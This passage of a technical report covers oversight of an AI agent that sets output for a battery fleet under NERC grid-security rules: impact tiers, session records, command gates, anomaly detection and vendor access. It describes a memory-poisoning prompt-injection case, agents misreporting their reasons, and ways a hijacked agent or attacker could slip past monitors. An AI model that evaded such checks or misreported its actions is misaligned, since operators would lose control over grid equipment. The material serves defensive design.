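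Neither the recommended changes to the standards nor the roadmap's list of developments to keep monitoring includes AI agents. The timing helps explain this, since NERC surveyed the industry in July 2025, before equipment makers began announcing many agents. NERC also favoured controls that help against many risks at once, such as multi-factor authentication, which would protect the accounts of people who write an agent's instructions.

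The roadmap may still affect the battery agent indirectly. NERC recommends continued attention to aggregators, which are companies that control many small energy resources together. It describes an attacker using an aggregator's cloud platform to send harmful commands to thousands of inverters. A future rule that ranked such platforms by their combined megawatts could cover the battery agent without mentioning AI. It would also cover a conventional program that controlled the same batteries, which seems right for a tier based on harm.

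### An illustrative tier table

The following table is an example for the battery agent and is not part of any standard. It combines the agent's degree of authority with the largest change in output it could cause in 15 minutes. Each tier includes the controls of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Authority and megawatts | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads data only | Own account; a one-way copy of plant data |
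| 2 | Advises on any number of megawatts, or acts after approval on less than 300 MW | Independent readings for the operator; planted errors; a command gate if the agent can send commands |
| 3 | Acts after approval on 300 MW or more, or acts alone on less than 300 MW | A fleet-wide limit; tests before each model update; vetting of anyone who can edit its instructions or limits |
| 4 | Acts alone on 300 MW or more | A second gate at each site; a conventional program ready to take over; an operator on shift who can switch to it |

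Under the table's counting rules, charging counts as well as discharging, and copies that share a model count as one agent. A gate's limit counts only if the agent can't edit or bypass the gate.

The battery agent's fleet limit of 50 MW per round lets it change 150 MW in 15 minutes on its own, which puts it in tier 3. If the company raised the limit to 120 MW per round to get faster ramps, the agent could change 360 MW in 15 minutes and would move to tier 4. Without a gate, it would then not meet the requirements of any tier that allows it to act alone.

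Splitting the agent no longer lowers its tier. If the east and west copies each had their own 50 MW limit, together they could change 300 MW in 15 minutes, which is tier 4. The company could keep them in tier 3 by limiting each copy to 25 MW.

An advising agent stays in tier 2 only while its operators catch the planted errors. If they miss most of the errors, the company should classify the agent using the row for agents that act alone, and count every megawatt the operators could move on its advice. This would mean tier 4 for the whole fleet.

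The 300 MW boundary comes from the CIP-002 threshold for systems that automatically disconnect customers' demand, and it would be wrong for some grids. A sudden change of 50 MW could be serious on a small island, while a large mainland grid might absorb several hundred. The 15-minute window also needs supporting rules, such as a minimum charge level.

### When to classify the agent again

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the COGNITO assessment periodically, for example once a year or when a company considers a new use for AI. That is sensible for a company's overall plans, but too slow for an individual agent. If the supplier updates the model every two months, there could be seven new versions between two CIP-002 reviews. The company should instead reassess the agent when one of these events occurs:

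- **A new tool.** The read-only assistant moves from tier 1 to tier 3 or 4 when it gains the power to write setpoints by itself. A tool that only reads another data source may leave the tier unchanged, but it gives attackers another place to plant instructions.
- **A new site.** If the 21st battery is behind the fleet gate, the 150 MW figure stays the same. If someone connects it directly, the agent can swing that site by 160 MW in one round. The total is then 310 MW, enough for tier 4.
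- **A new model.** The megawatts don't change, so the tier may not either, but the old test results no longer count for much. The company could reduce the fleet limit to 10 MW per round until the new version has passed its tests.
- **Changed limits.** Doubling the fleet limit from 50 to 100 MW takes the 15-minute change to 300 MW and the agent to tier 4. An engineer can do this by editing one number.

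Even with a written procedure, engineers will fail to report some of these events, especially small edits made in a hurry. The company can catch them more reliably by adding the list of sites, the limits and the tier to the signed record of the agent's approved model, instructions and tools. The token service can then refuse the agent whenever its current settings differ from that record. If an engineer added a write tool in June, it wouldn't work until someone had reclassified the agent. This check would still miss unreported model updates.

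If every change required a full review, engineers would save up small fixes or look for ways around the process. Software can instead recalculate the agent's authority and the megawatts it controls after each edit, and request a person's decision only if the tier goes up. A person should always decide whether to approve a new model, because the recalculation doesn't measure whether the new model is more likely to misuse what it controls.

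## Session monitoring and records

An agent's impact tier depends on the most it could do. To find out what the agent did, and to notice problems as they happen, an owner needs records and a way to check them. For human users, both are organized by session.

### A person's session and an agent's

When an engineer logs in through the jump host at 14:00 and logs out at 14:40, her session has a clear start and end. The same person does roughly the same job with the same permissions throughout, and an idle timer disconnects her if she walks away. Anyone who later wants to know what happened at 14:25 can review 40 minutes of activity and ask her about it.

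The battery agent has no such natural bounds. If each network connection counts as a session, the agent may have 5,760 sessions a day, one per setpoint. If a session lasts as long as the program runs, one session may last a month and contain 172,800 commands. An idle timer won't end it, because the agent is never idle for more than five minutes.

An agent can also change during a long run. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness, the ordinary code that runs between calls to the model, replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users set. Suppose an operator tells the battery agent on Monday to keep site 7 below 60 MW until someone replaces a fan. By Wednesday the agent may no longer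 have that instruction, even though its login and connection are the same.

When one agent delegates work to another, it becomes unclear which agent the session belongs to. Suppose the battery agent asks a diagnostic agent to find out why site 7 keeps raising alarms. If the diagnostic agent uses the battery agent's connection, a reviewer can't tell from the log which agent did what. If the diagnostic agent opens its own connection, it may still be working hours after the battery agent has moved on to another task.

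Restarts cause a different problem. An agent that crashes and resumes from saved notes has a new login but an old task, and perhaps old approvals. Say an operator approves one extra increase of 20 MW at site 7. The agent sends the command, crashes before saving that fact, and asks for a permit again when it restarts. A one-use permit doesn't help if the issuer grants a fresh one under the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found this failure in agents that retried, delegated or resumed work. The remedy was for the issuer to keep a lasting count of how often each approval had been used. (Repeating "hold 60 MW" would do no harm, but repeating "add 20 MW" would.)

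### Bounds by task, time and authority

An owner could define an agent's session as the period in which one approved configuration of the agent does one task under one grant of authority, up to a fixed deadline. The session would then end when the task is finished, the deadline passes, or anyone changes the agent's model, tools, sites or limits.

For the battery fleet, the task would be sending setpoints to the 20 sites, and the session would end no later than the end of the shift, when the incoming operator renews the agent's grant, which starts the next session. If an engineer installs a new model at 11:00, the current session ends and another begins, so no session mixes two model versions. Diagnosing the alarms at site 7 is a separate task with its own session, perhaps an hour of read-only access. The diagnostic agent's session lists the battery agent's session as its parent and can't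 outlast it.

A restart also begins a new session, even if the task is the same. The harness gives the agent the instructions still in force, the last accepted setpoints and any unused approvals, all from a store the agent can't edit. It does not reload the old conversation. The operator can read the same list at the start of each shift, which is how the 60 MW limit at site 7 would stay in effect until Wednesday.

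When a new session starts at a shift change, the agent loses context that might have helped it. A changeover at a bad moment could also interrupt a ramp, so the new session should be ready before the old one ends. If the agent gradually empties a battery between noon and 17:00, a shift change at 14:00 splits the evidence between two sessions, and each half may look harmless. The records therefore have to link each session to the one before.

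Keeping sessions short doesn't clear an agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it and later recalled them on other websites. Every saved note should therefore carry a label with its source, so that the agent doesn't later mistake text from a repair order for an operator's instruction.

### What a useful record holds

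Suppose the agent raises the output of site 7 at 17:05. A complete record of that one command would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity and version | Battery agent, afternoon session, model version 5.2 | Harness |
| Instructions | Approved instruction file, plus the 60 MW limit at site 7 | Harness |
| Data read | Power price at 17:04, charge of 71%, one maintenance note, each with its source | Harness |
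| Tool calls | Price query, charge query and setpoint request, with the results | Harness |
| Command | Change the setpoint from 40 to 48 MW | Gate |
| Gate decision | Passed, under version 9 of the limits | Gate |
| Approver | Nobody for this command; the shift operator for the session | Gate |
| Plant's response | 47.8 MW at the grid meter 20 seconds later | SCADA server |

Three systems write the record, so the company can compare their entries. On a day with no refusals, the harness, the gate and the SCADA server should each have 5,760 setpoints from the agent. If the gate has one that the harness lacks, something else may be using the agent's credentials. If the SCADA server has one that the gate lacks, a command may have gone around the gate. This comparison needs no AI and should rarely raise a false alarm if the three clocks agree.

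CISA and its partners recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and of anything that relies on them, so that investigators can trace AI decisions. They also advise collecting access and traffic logs for AI systems and tracking outbound data by device and identity.

The agencies want the AI's identity in the log to be distinct from ordinary user and machine identifiers. In the fleet, a conventional program may be on standby to take over from the agent. If both use the same service account, the log won't show which of them was running the batteries at 17:05.

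The agencies suggest an audit trail of operating data, such as timestamps, inputs and outputs, for the read-only maintenance system in their guidance. Records for an agent that sends commands also need to include the items in the last three rows of the table. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, some of the data in the earlier rows may exist only in the supplier's logs, and the contract will determine whether the owner can see it.

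### Screen recordings and the agent's own explanation

Recording the screen and keystrokes works reasonably well for people because it captures most of what an engineer saw and did. The battery agent sends requests directly to the broker and has no screen or keyboard to record. Even if it worked through an operator screen, a video would only show the agent typing 48 into a box, not the price feed, the saved note, the model version or the gate's decision.

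When an agent works through a screen, screenshots of a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for text records. Shah and Kathrotia still recommend archiving the screenshots, because nobody can retrieve an old screen later.

Asking the agent why it sent a command produces more output from the same model. An answer such as "the price of power had risen" may well be correct, but an LLM can write an equally plausible one when the real cause was a hidden instruction, an outdated note or a random draw. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. CISA and its partners encourage owners to explore tools for explaining AI decisions, but they consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT.

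Repeating an agent's decision gives better evidence of its cause than the agent's own explanation. If the agent attributes an increase in output to a higher price, an engineer can reload the recorded inputs and run the same model version 50 times with the real price and 50 times with the lower price from an hour earlier. If the agent raises the output in 45 of the first 50 runs and 44 of the second, the price was probably not the cause. If it does so in 45 of the first 50 and only 3 of the second, the results support the explanation. This test needs a complete record and a model version that the supplier still runs. The explanation is still useful for choosing which input to change first.

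### Auditing the steps between commands

Shah and Kathrotia, who both work at Google, start from the observation that ordinary agent logs list prompts and tool calls but omit what happens to information in between. They identify eight points where the harness moves information:

- observation, when the agent reads something;
- context assembly, when the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and saved memories;
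- compaction;
- memory writes;
- consolidation, when the harness merges saved notes;
- actions;
- rollback to an earlier state after an error;
- delegation to another agent.

The harness can corrupt information at these points by letting in unchecked content, losing details in rewriting, or restoring only part of an earlier state. For example, consolidation might turn "A contractor thinks the site 7 alarm is faulty" into "the site 7 alarm is faulty", losing the attribution and making the claim sound much more authoritative. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

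In this design, the harness writes a record at each of the eight points. Each record includes the time, the session, who acted, under what approval and how often that approval has been used. It also includes a source label and a hash for each input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain of hashes.

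The hash chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the harness or can rewrite the entire store. At the service company, one administrator might be able to do both. The company could send the latest hash to the site owners every hour, which would make it much harder to rewrite older records unnoticed.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a reused approval or an instruction lost in compaction.

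| Records kept | Faults caught | Normal runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common tracing format for AI agents | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight points, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight points, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks missed only instructions that disappeared when the harness paraphrased them, and detecting those omissions requires a language model. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the labels that link outputs to inputs.

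Such records take too little time and storage to justify skipping them. Writing the fixed part of a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the record type. Action records averaged 711 bytes, so a month of the battery agent's commands would fill about 123 megabytes, though the data it read would need more space.

The detection rates are less impressive than they look because the researchers planted the faults at the points their records cover. The test involved no industrial plant, and the researchers say the design still needs evaluation on live LLM workloads. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%. If one run corresponds to one five-minute round, that could mean up to 216 false alarms a month. The best-supported finding is that the tool-call log is weak, and an owner who keeps only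 the gate's records has roughly the same information as that log.

### Logging duties under CIP-007

The grid rules require much less. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the logging standard now in force, requires logs of at least three types of event: successful logins, failed access or login attempts, and detected malicious code. Commands are not included, so if the battery agent logs in once and stays connected for a month, one log entry could satisfy the standard for all 172,800 setpoints.

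The duties apply to high- and medium-impact systems and to associated equipment, such as the systems that control access to them. Some cover only part of the medium tier:

| Duty | High impact | Medium impact |
|---|---|---|
| Log the three types of event | Yes | Yes |
| Raise an alert for malicious code or a logging failure | Yes | Only with external routable connectivity |
| Keep the logs for 90 days | Yes | Only at control centres |
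| Review a summary or sample every 15 days | Yes | No |

External routable connectivity means, roughly, that someone outside the electronic perimeter can reach the system over a routable protocol. The battery company's control room is medium impact, so it must record logins and keep the logs for 90 days where technically feasible, but this standard doesn't require anyone to read them. The 20 low-impact sites have none of these duties. Logging is also required only where a system is capable of it, so many old controllers are exempt.

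NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the successor, keeps the same three types of event and mainly adds shared infrastructure, such as computers that host many virtual machines. Its corrected version, 7.1, takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). The duty to keep logs will then apply "per system capability" instead of where technically feasible. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order approving the new versions, calls this phrase a "self-implementing exception" and addresses concerns about its use across the standards. An owner whose SCADA software can't record which agent sent a command may be able to rely on such an exception, so it is worth asking for that feature before buying.

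### Network monitoring under CIP-015

A newer NERC standard, *CIP-015-1*, covers activity after login. Owners must collect data on traffic inside the electronic perimeter, detect anomalies and evaluate them to decide what to do. They must keep the data on each anomaly at least until they have finished dealing with it, and protect the data against tampering. The standard applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity, so it does not cover the battery sites either.

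FERC (2025) approved the first version of the standard, effective 2 September 2025, but ordered NERC to extend it. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator IESO, explains that the first version left out systems outside the perimeter that control electronic or physical access. Dragos' *NERC CIP-015-2* lists jump hosts and remote-access servers among these systems. The first version would therefore have left part of an agent's route into the plant unmonitored.

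FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the schedule:

| From | Networks that owners must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Inside the perimeters of high- and medium-impact control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems for those control centres, including jump hosts |
| 1 October 2030 | Other medium-impact systems |
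| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems for those other systems |

(The medium-impact systems in the table are those with external routable connectivity.) A company that connects an agent through a jump host today therefore has about three years before it must monitor the traffic there. Dragos reports that only 46% of the OT environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring products, and the sites it assesses may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many owners still have a lot of monitoring to build.

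Network monitoring is well suited to detecting unusual connections. The battery agent contacts the same systems on the same schedule, so a connection to an unfamiliar controller would stand out. In the Booz Allen test, where agents explored a network they had never seen, monitoring could have given an early warning. It is less suited to detecting a harmful setpoint, which travels over the same connection as a good one, in a message of the same size and format. CIP-015-1 also doesn't require owners to keep traffic unrelated to an anomaly, so if nobody notices the harmful setpoint for a week, the network data may be gone.

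### Three layers of detection

An owner who wants to catch bad commands has to build checks of its own. They fall into three layers, which miss different things.

Monitoring starts with the fixed rules that the command gate already applies, and the gate's refusals are useful alarms. A single refused request may mean little, but 20 in an hour suggest that the agent is confused or that someone is probing the limits. Rules can also cover actions the agent should have taken, such as lowering a site's output within two rounds of a temperature alarm. In a coding benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, failures to take required actions outnumbered forbidden actions, and off-the-shelf models recognised at most 49% of the problems. A timer that checks for an expected command is simpler and more reliable than these models. However, fixed rules catch only the problems an engineer has anticipated.

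The next layer detects departures from the agent's usual pattern. CISA and its partners suggest anomaly detection, and their maintenance example uses statistical process control, which flags values outside the normal range. For the fleet, the company could calculate the usual change in output for each hour of the day and flag any change more than three standard deviations from it.

A conventional program makes this fairly easy, because its outputs change only when its inputs or its code do. An agent's usual pattern is much harder to define:

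- The agent may respond to the same readings in several acceptable ways, so the normal range has to be wide.
- A month contains 8,640 rounds but only 30 evening peaks and perhaps one heatwave. The agent's best decisions may come on the strangest days, when they look most abnormal.
- A model update or an edited instruction can change the pattern overnight, and the old data then describes a different agent.
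- If the agent drifts slowly, a detector that keeps learning from its behaviour will come to accept the drift as normal.
- An attacker who knows the pattern can stay inside it.

Comparing the agent with a conventional scheduler that gets the same prices and charge levels avoids some of these problems. The software flags any difference of more than 20 MW at a site. The comparison still works after a model update and during a heatwave, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the scheduler is right. Some differences are expected, because the company would have no reason to pay for an agent that always matched the scheduler.

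The last layer checks measurements against the physical effect that a command should have. If a battery with a capacity of *E* megawatt-hours discharges at *P* megawatts for *t* hours, its charge should fall by about

*P* × *t* / *E*

Suppose site 7 can store 320 megawatt-hours. When it discharges at 40 MW, its charge should fall by about one percentage point every five minutes, or slightly more because of losses. If the screen shows 40 MW for half an hour and the charge hasn't moved, at least one reading is false. The equipment may have ignored the command, a sensor may have failed, or someone may be falsifying the display. The readings for this check should come from separate instruments, such as the battery management system and the meter at the grid connection. If they all pass through one gateway, anyone who controls it can make them agree.

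Physical checks are hard to fake, but they test whether the equipment followed the command, not whether the command was wise. If the agent orders a battery to empty at noon, the battery's charge will match the formula even if the order was a mistake. The company can catch such mistakes by using the same formula to predict the charge. At 40 MW, site 7 would fall from 90% to 60% in 2.4 hours, so if it starts discharging at noon, software can immediately warn that the charge will drop below the 60% floor before 16:00.

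### 1,728 false alarms for one real event

Harmful commands are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose that one of the 172,800 commands in a month is harmful. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 1% of the other 172,799, which is about 1,728. If it also catches the harmful one, the chance that any given alarm is real is

1 / (1 + 1,728) ≈ 0.06%

An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 1,728 times out of 1,729. CISA and its partners tell owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, but they give no figures.

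| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real | Time spent on false alarms, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,728 | 1 in 1,729 | 288 hours |
| 0.1% | 173 | 1 in 174 | 29 hours |
| 0.01% | 17 | 1 in 18 | 3 hours |
| 0.0006% | 1 | 1 in 2 | 10 minutes |

At 1%, the operator would get about 19 false alarms a shift, or one every 25 minutes. Someone has to be at the desk for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, and false alarms would take up 40% of that time. If one command in 100 also needs the operator's approval, she would be interrupted about every 12 minutes. Hiring a second person would cover the hours but do little to keep either of them attentive, because neither could expect to see a real event more than once a month. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

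The three-standard-deviation rule isn't good enough either. If the changes followed a bell curve, it would flag about 0.27% of normal commands, or 467 a month, and real data usually has more extreme values than a bell curve.

The company could reduce the number of false alarms by judging each round as a whole. A 1% rate would then produce 86 false alarms a month instead of 1,728, but one bad setpoint might go unnoticed among 19 good ones. The company could also raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same command only 0.01% of the time, or 17 times a month. But if each catches 90% of harmful commands, also independently, both will catch only 81%. Their errors may not be independent either, since a heatwave may set off both at once.

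Better records also reduce false alarms. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. If the battery company's detector has a record that an operator approved an unusual ramp at 17:00, it doesn't need to report the ramp to her at 17:05.

Even when an alarm is correct, the operator may respond too late. During a ten-minute investigation, the agent sends two more rounds of commands, which can change the fleet's output by another 100 MW under the 50 MW limit. Software could block suspicious commands without that delay, but it would also act on every false alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would block about 58 good commands a day. Most of these blocks would do little harm, since blocking a change of 8 MW leaves a site slightly off target until a later round. A few could be dangerous,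 such as blocking a command to reduce the load on an overheating rack. If each alarm cut off the agent's access, the agent would rarely run for more than half an hour.

The more often a check is wrong, the milder its automatic response should therefore be. The gate can refuse any command that breaks a fixed rule, because violations are unambiguous. When physical readings contradict each other, software can hold the site's output steady and call an operator, as long as the battery's own protection can still reduce that output. An unusual pattern justifies a milder response, such as cutting the site's limit from 8 MW to 2.5 MW per round until someone has looked into it. That would slow a hijacked agent by more than two-thirds, and if the alarm is false, the company loses a little income from the slower ramp. An attacker trying to shut the agent down would also gain less by deliberately setting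 off alarms.

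## Vendors that supply, host or operate the agent

Much of what shapes the battery agent's behaviour belongs to other companies, so the owner of site 7 may not be able to monitor it. The owner hires the service company, which rents a language model from a developer. The developer may run that model in a cloud host's data centres. The company that made the inverters may also have a maintenance connection to the site. Each of these companies could affect how the battery runs, and the owner may never have dealt with the developer or the cloud host.

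### Four companies behind one setpoint

A typical arrangement might look like this, though the details depend on the products and contracts:

| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off | Contract with the site owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | Readings from its own inverters and batteries | Firmware and device settings | Its support and, on some products, the equipment | Usually |
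| Service company | Everything the agent reads and sends at all 20 sites | The agent's instructions, tools and limits, and the choice of model | The agent | Yes |
| Model developer | The text the agent sends to the model | The model and its safety filters | The model, or the service company's account | Usually not |
| Cloud host | Network traffic and possibly the data it processes | The computers the model runs on | Those computers | No |

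The last column matters because most of an owner's rights over these companies come from contracts. If the developer changes its model, it may tell its customer, the service company, but has no duty to tell the owner of site 7.

The US Department of Energy addressed these chains in a voluntary guide to cloud security, published on 1 December 2026. According to *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the guide covers companies that rent computers to run their own software and companies that buy a finished service. The seller of a finished service may itself run on another company's cloud, and the buyer may be unable to see what the seller depends on. The guide lists controls for the cloud provider under 56 topics, and Ampyx Cyber suggests giving that list to vendors during procurement.

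The equipment maker's engineers may reach the inverters over a connection that bypasses the command gate. If all 20 sites use the same make of inverter, one faulty firmware update could stop 1,600 MW, even with the agent limited to 50 MW per round, because the gate checks megawatts, not firmware. The owners should keep the maker's connection closed between maintenance visits and install each update at one site before the other 19.

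### Who counts as a vendor

NERC's explanatory notes to CIP-013, its supply-chain standard, describe vendors as the parties that a responsible company or its affiliates contract with for BES Cyber Systems and related services. Which companies count as the battery fleet's vendors therefore depends on who has registered with NERC as the generator operator.

If the service company has registered, the agent is the company's own system, and the model developer is arguably the company's vendor. If each site's owner has registered instead, the service company is the vendor, and the developer probably isn't one, because it has no contract with the owners. The vendor rules would then apply to the service company, which runs the agent, but not to the developer, which can replace the agent's model.

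### A vendor session that never ends

CIP-005-7 requires owners to be able to identify and disable a vendor's active sessions on high-impact systems and on medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity. This requirement applies to an agent's sessions too. On the systems that control access to those high- and medium-impact systems, such as jump hosts, owners must also be able to end connections that a vendor started and control whether the vendor can reconnect.

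A list of active sessions shows an operator when a technician has connected, but it is less useful for monitoring an agent. An agent connected all day is always on the list, and its entry looks the same during an attack as during normal operation. If the agent connects for only ten seconds in every five minutes, an operator who checks at a random moment will usually miss it. A more useful list would show every vendor with permission to connect, when that permission expires and when the vendor last sent a command.

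Disabling a session also does less to stop an agent, which may reconnect within minutes. The wording on reconnection applies only to access-control systems, but it is the better test for an agent on any system. The owner has to block the agent's account and network path as well as its current connection.

That wording also has a gap, because it covers only connections the vendor initiates. If the site's gateway connects outward to collect setpoints, the vendor could argue that it didn't initiate the connection. The general duty to identify and disable vendor sessions would still apply, because it doesn't depend on who starts the connection.

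The 20 batteries are low impact, so they come under CIP-003-9 instead. ReliabilityFirst gives its effective date as 1 April 2026. Where a vendor has electronic remote access to a low-impact site, the owner needs ways to:

- determine that the vendor has access;
- disable that access;
- detect known or suspected malicious communications over it.

The first duty is easy to meet on paper because an agent is constantly connected, so the answer is always yes. The detection duty has the same weakness as all network monitoring, because a harmful setpoint looks like a useful one. These sites will not have to authenticate users until Order 918's later version takes effect in 2029.

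The owner can choose how to disable access, for example by changing a firewall rule or unplugging a cable. This suits small owners, but it works less well when one agent serves 20 of them. If the service company's manager has to phone each owner in turn and each call takes ten minutes, the last site stays connected for 200 minutes, during which the agent sends 40 more rounds of setpoints. The service company could stop the agent itself in seconds, but the owners would then be relying on the company whose system has failed or come under attack. Each owner therefore needs a switch that its own operator can use without calling anyone.

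Auditors are likely to look at these duties. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's audit priorities for 2027 include the relevant requirements of CIP-003-9, CIP-005-7 and CIP-013-2. They also include "aggregation of control", which describes the battery fleet well. Under the plan, auditors aren't expected to check every item at every company.

### Buying an agent under CIP-013

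CIP-013-2 requires a plan for managing supply-chain risks to high- and medium-impact systems and the systems that control access to them. For the battery fleet, it would cover the control room but not the sites. The plan must include a way to assess the risks of new products and of moving from one vendor to another. It must also address six subjects when the company buys something:

| Subject | Ordinary software | A hosted AI agent |
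|---|---|---|
| Notice of security incidents | A break-in at the supplier | Also an agent that acts outside its task at another customer |
| Coordinated response | The supplier prepares a fix | The parties also need to agree who stops the agent |
| Notice when a representative should lose access | A technician leaves the company | No clear equivalent; an unsafe model version is the closest |
| Disclosure of known vulnerabilities | A flaw that a patch will close | Prompt injection, which has no complete patch |
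| Checks that software is genuine and unaltered | A signature on the file | The buyer has no model file to check |
| Controls on remote access the vendor initiates | An agreed maintenance window | A connection that is in use all day |

The table shows why a company can follow CIP-013 and still learn little about an agent. For example, the software integrity check protects against tampering with an update on its way from the supplier, but with a hosted model, the company receives only answers rather than the model's files. The developer could verify those files itself, but the company would have to trust the developer's report.

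The standard also has limits that aren't specific to AI. It doesn't require a company to renegotiate existing contracts, and the duty to carry out the plan doesn't cover the actual contract terms or the vendor's performance. A company can therefore ask for notice of incidents, fail to get it, and still comply. If a vendor adds an agent to software the company bought in 2024, there may be no new purchase for the plan to cover.

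### IEC 62443-2-4 for service providers

IEC 62443-2-4 sets security requirements for companies that integrate or maintain industrial control systems. It lists the capabilities they should be able to offer an owner in 12 areas, including staffing, remote access, configuration management, accounts, event logging, patching, and backup and recovery. For remote access, a provider should be able to document each connection and get the owner's approval before using it. The standard also defines four maturity levels for how consistently a provider follows its own procedures.

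Unlike CIP-003-9, it covers much of what happens inside the service company, such as who can edit the agent's configuration and whether anyone has tested the backups. That makes it a good basis for a contract where CIP requires little, including at batteries outside the Bulk Electric System.

However, literally requiring approval before each of the agent's connections would mean 5,760 approvals a day, so approving each session would be more sensible. The staffing requirements, like the CIP personnel rules, can cover the people who write the agent's instructions, but they don't require testing of the agent itself.

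A certificate under the standard also shows only that a provider has certain capabilities. The owner still has to specify which of them it wants at its site and check that the provider uses them.

### Why grid control stays out of the cloud

Companies with medium- and high-impact systems hardly use the cloud for operational technology, although the CIP standards don't prohibit or mention it. Alrich explains why in *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”* (2025). Auditors want records of patching and configuration changes for each device. A cloud provider can't supply these records because its service runs on many physical and virtual machines in several data centres and keeps moving between them.

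The number of requirements is another deterrent. According to a post on Energy Central, ten requirements and parts apply to cloud software that uses sensitive information about grid systems, but more than 100 apply to a BES Cyber System that runs in the cloud.

Small companies can use the cloud more freely until they grow. Folkerth, who is on the NERC team drafting new cloud rules, says in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (2026) that some smaller generator operators already run their control centres in the cloud and are now crossing the 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact. His slides present his own views. The battery company would be in this position if it hosted its control room in the cloud and added its 19th site.

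Storing sensitive system information in the cloud has become easier because, since January 2024, the CIP rules have focused less on where it is stored and more on who can obtain and use it (Faulhefer, 2026, *BCSI in the Cloud*). An owner can encrypt its network diagrams and firewall rules, keep the keys, and store the files with a cloud provider that can't read them.

This solution doesn't work for an ordinary hosted language model, because the model has to read the text it works on. If the agent includes a firewall rule in its request, the developer's computers receive that rule in readable form. The battery agent doesn't need firewall rules to choose a setpoint. The harness can remove network addresses and diagrams before anything leaves the company, and send only prices, temperatures and charge levels.

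It is less clear whether the hosted model is part of a BES Cyber System. The model chooses the setpoints, and a wrong one could take effect well within 15 minutes, so the purpose of the rules suggests it should count. But the definition refers to a programmable device, and the service company can't identify which of the developer's machines handled the 17:05 request. The owner might argue that only its own server counts, because that server turns the model's answer into a command, but this would leave the most unpredictable part of the system outside the rules.

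### The 100-series proposal

NERC's proposed 100-series standards are meant to remove the evidence problem. They would set objectives, such as limiting access to what operations need, and let each company choose how to meet them. The company would write its methods into a system security plan and give auditors evidence that it had followed the plan. The plan would also record how the company and its cloud provider divide responsibilities, according to *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), a blog post by the training company HSI.

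Folkerth writes that a company could keep the existing standards for systems with no cloud component, but would have to use the 100 series for any system that has one. It could also use the 100 series for everything and run a single compliance programme. If the battery agent's hosted model counts as a cloud component, the service company may have to move its control-room system to the 100 series, even if every other part is in its own building.

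The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, but gave up because this required too many changes. In December 2025 it published a white paper on the new approach and received 45 sets of comments representing about 85 companies, which Folkerth describes as mostly positive. Many commenters worried about running two sets of standards indefinitely, and some wanted field trials before final approval.

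As of March 2026, the team planned to post the first ballot in September. Instead, an informal comment period ran from 8 July to 21 August. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), it covered draft language for CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113, and HSI expected formal comments and balloting later in the year. In late November, Faulhefer still described the series as proposed. Morgan Lewis reports that the goal is to finish the project by the end of 2027. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and companies would need time to adopt them. The CIP revisions that NERC began in 2016 become mandatory only in 2028, so an owner connecting an agent now should plan around the existing rules.

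Alrich thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He estimated in November 2025 that NERC would need two to three decades to write requirements for the 17 cloud-specific risks he and the drafting team had identified. He would instead make seven small changes to the current standards, accept independent security audits of cloud providers as evidence, and leave cloud-specific risks to voluntary guidelines from a group outside NERC.

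His estimate looks too pessimistic. It assumes each risk takes 18 months to two years of work, but one objective could cover several risks, and the team had draft language for four standards by the following July. His concern about evidence is more serious, because removing the device-by-device rules doesn't give the owner access to a developer's logs. Morgan Lewis similarly notes that a company may be able to show it has met an objective only if its provider keeps the right records and agrees to share them.

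Objectives can also be hard to audit. Alrich gives the example of the existing requirement to deploy methods to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code". An owner that only updates its software now and then could claim to comply, and an auditor would struggle to show which part of the requirement it had violated. An objective to limit an agent's access to operational need would be open to similar argument. The service company could say that its agent needs the full operator role at all 20 sites because it might have to open a breaker. The standard would be much stronger if the security plan had to list the commands the agent may send and the largest change they could cause.

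### Model updates as changes to the plant

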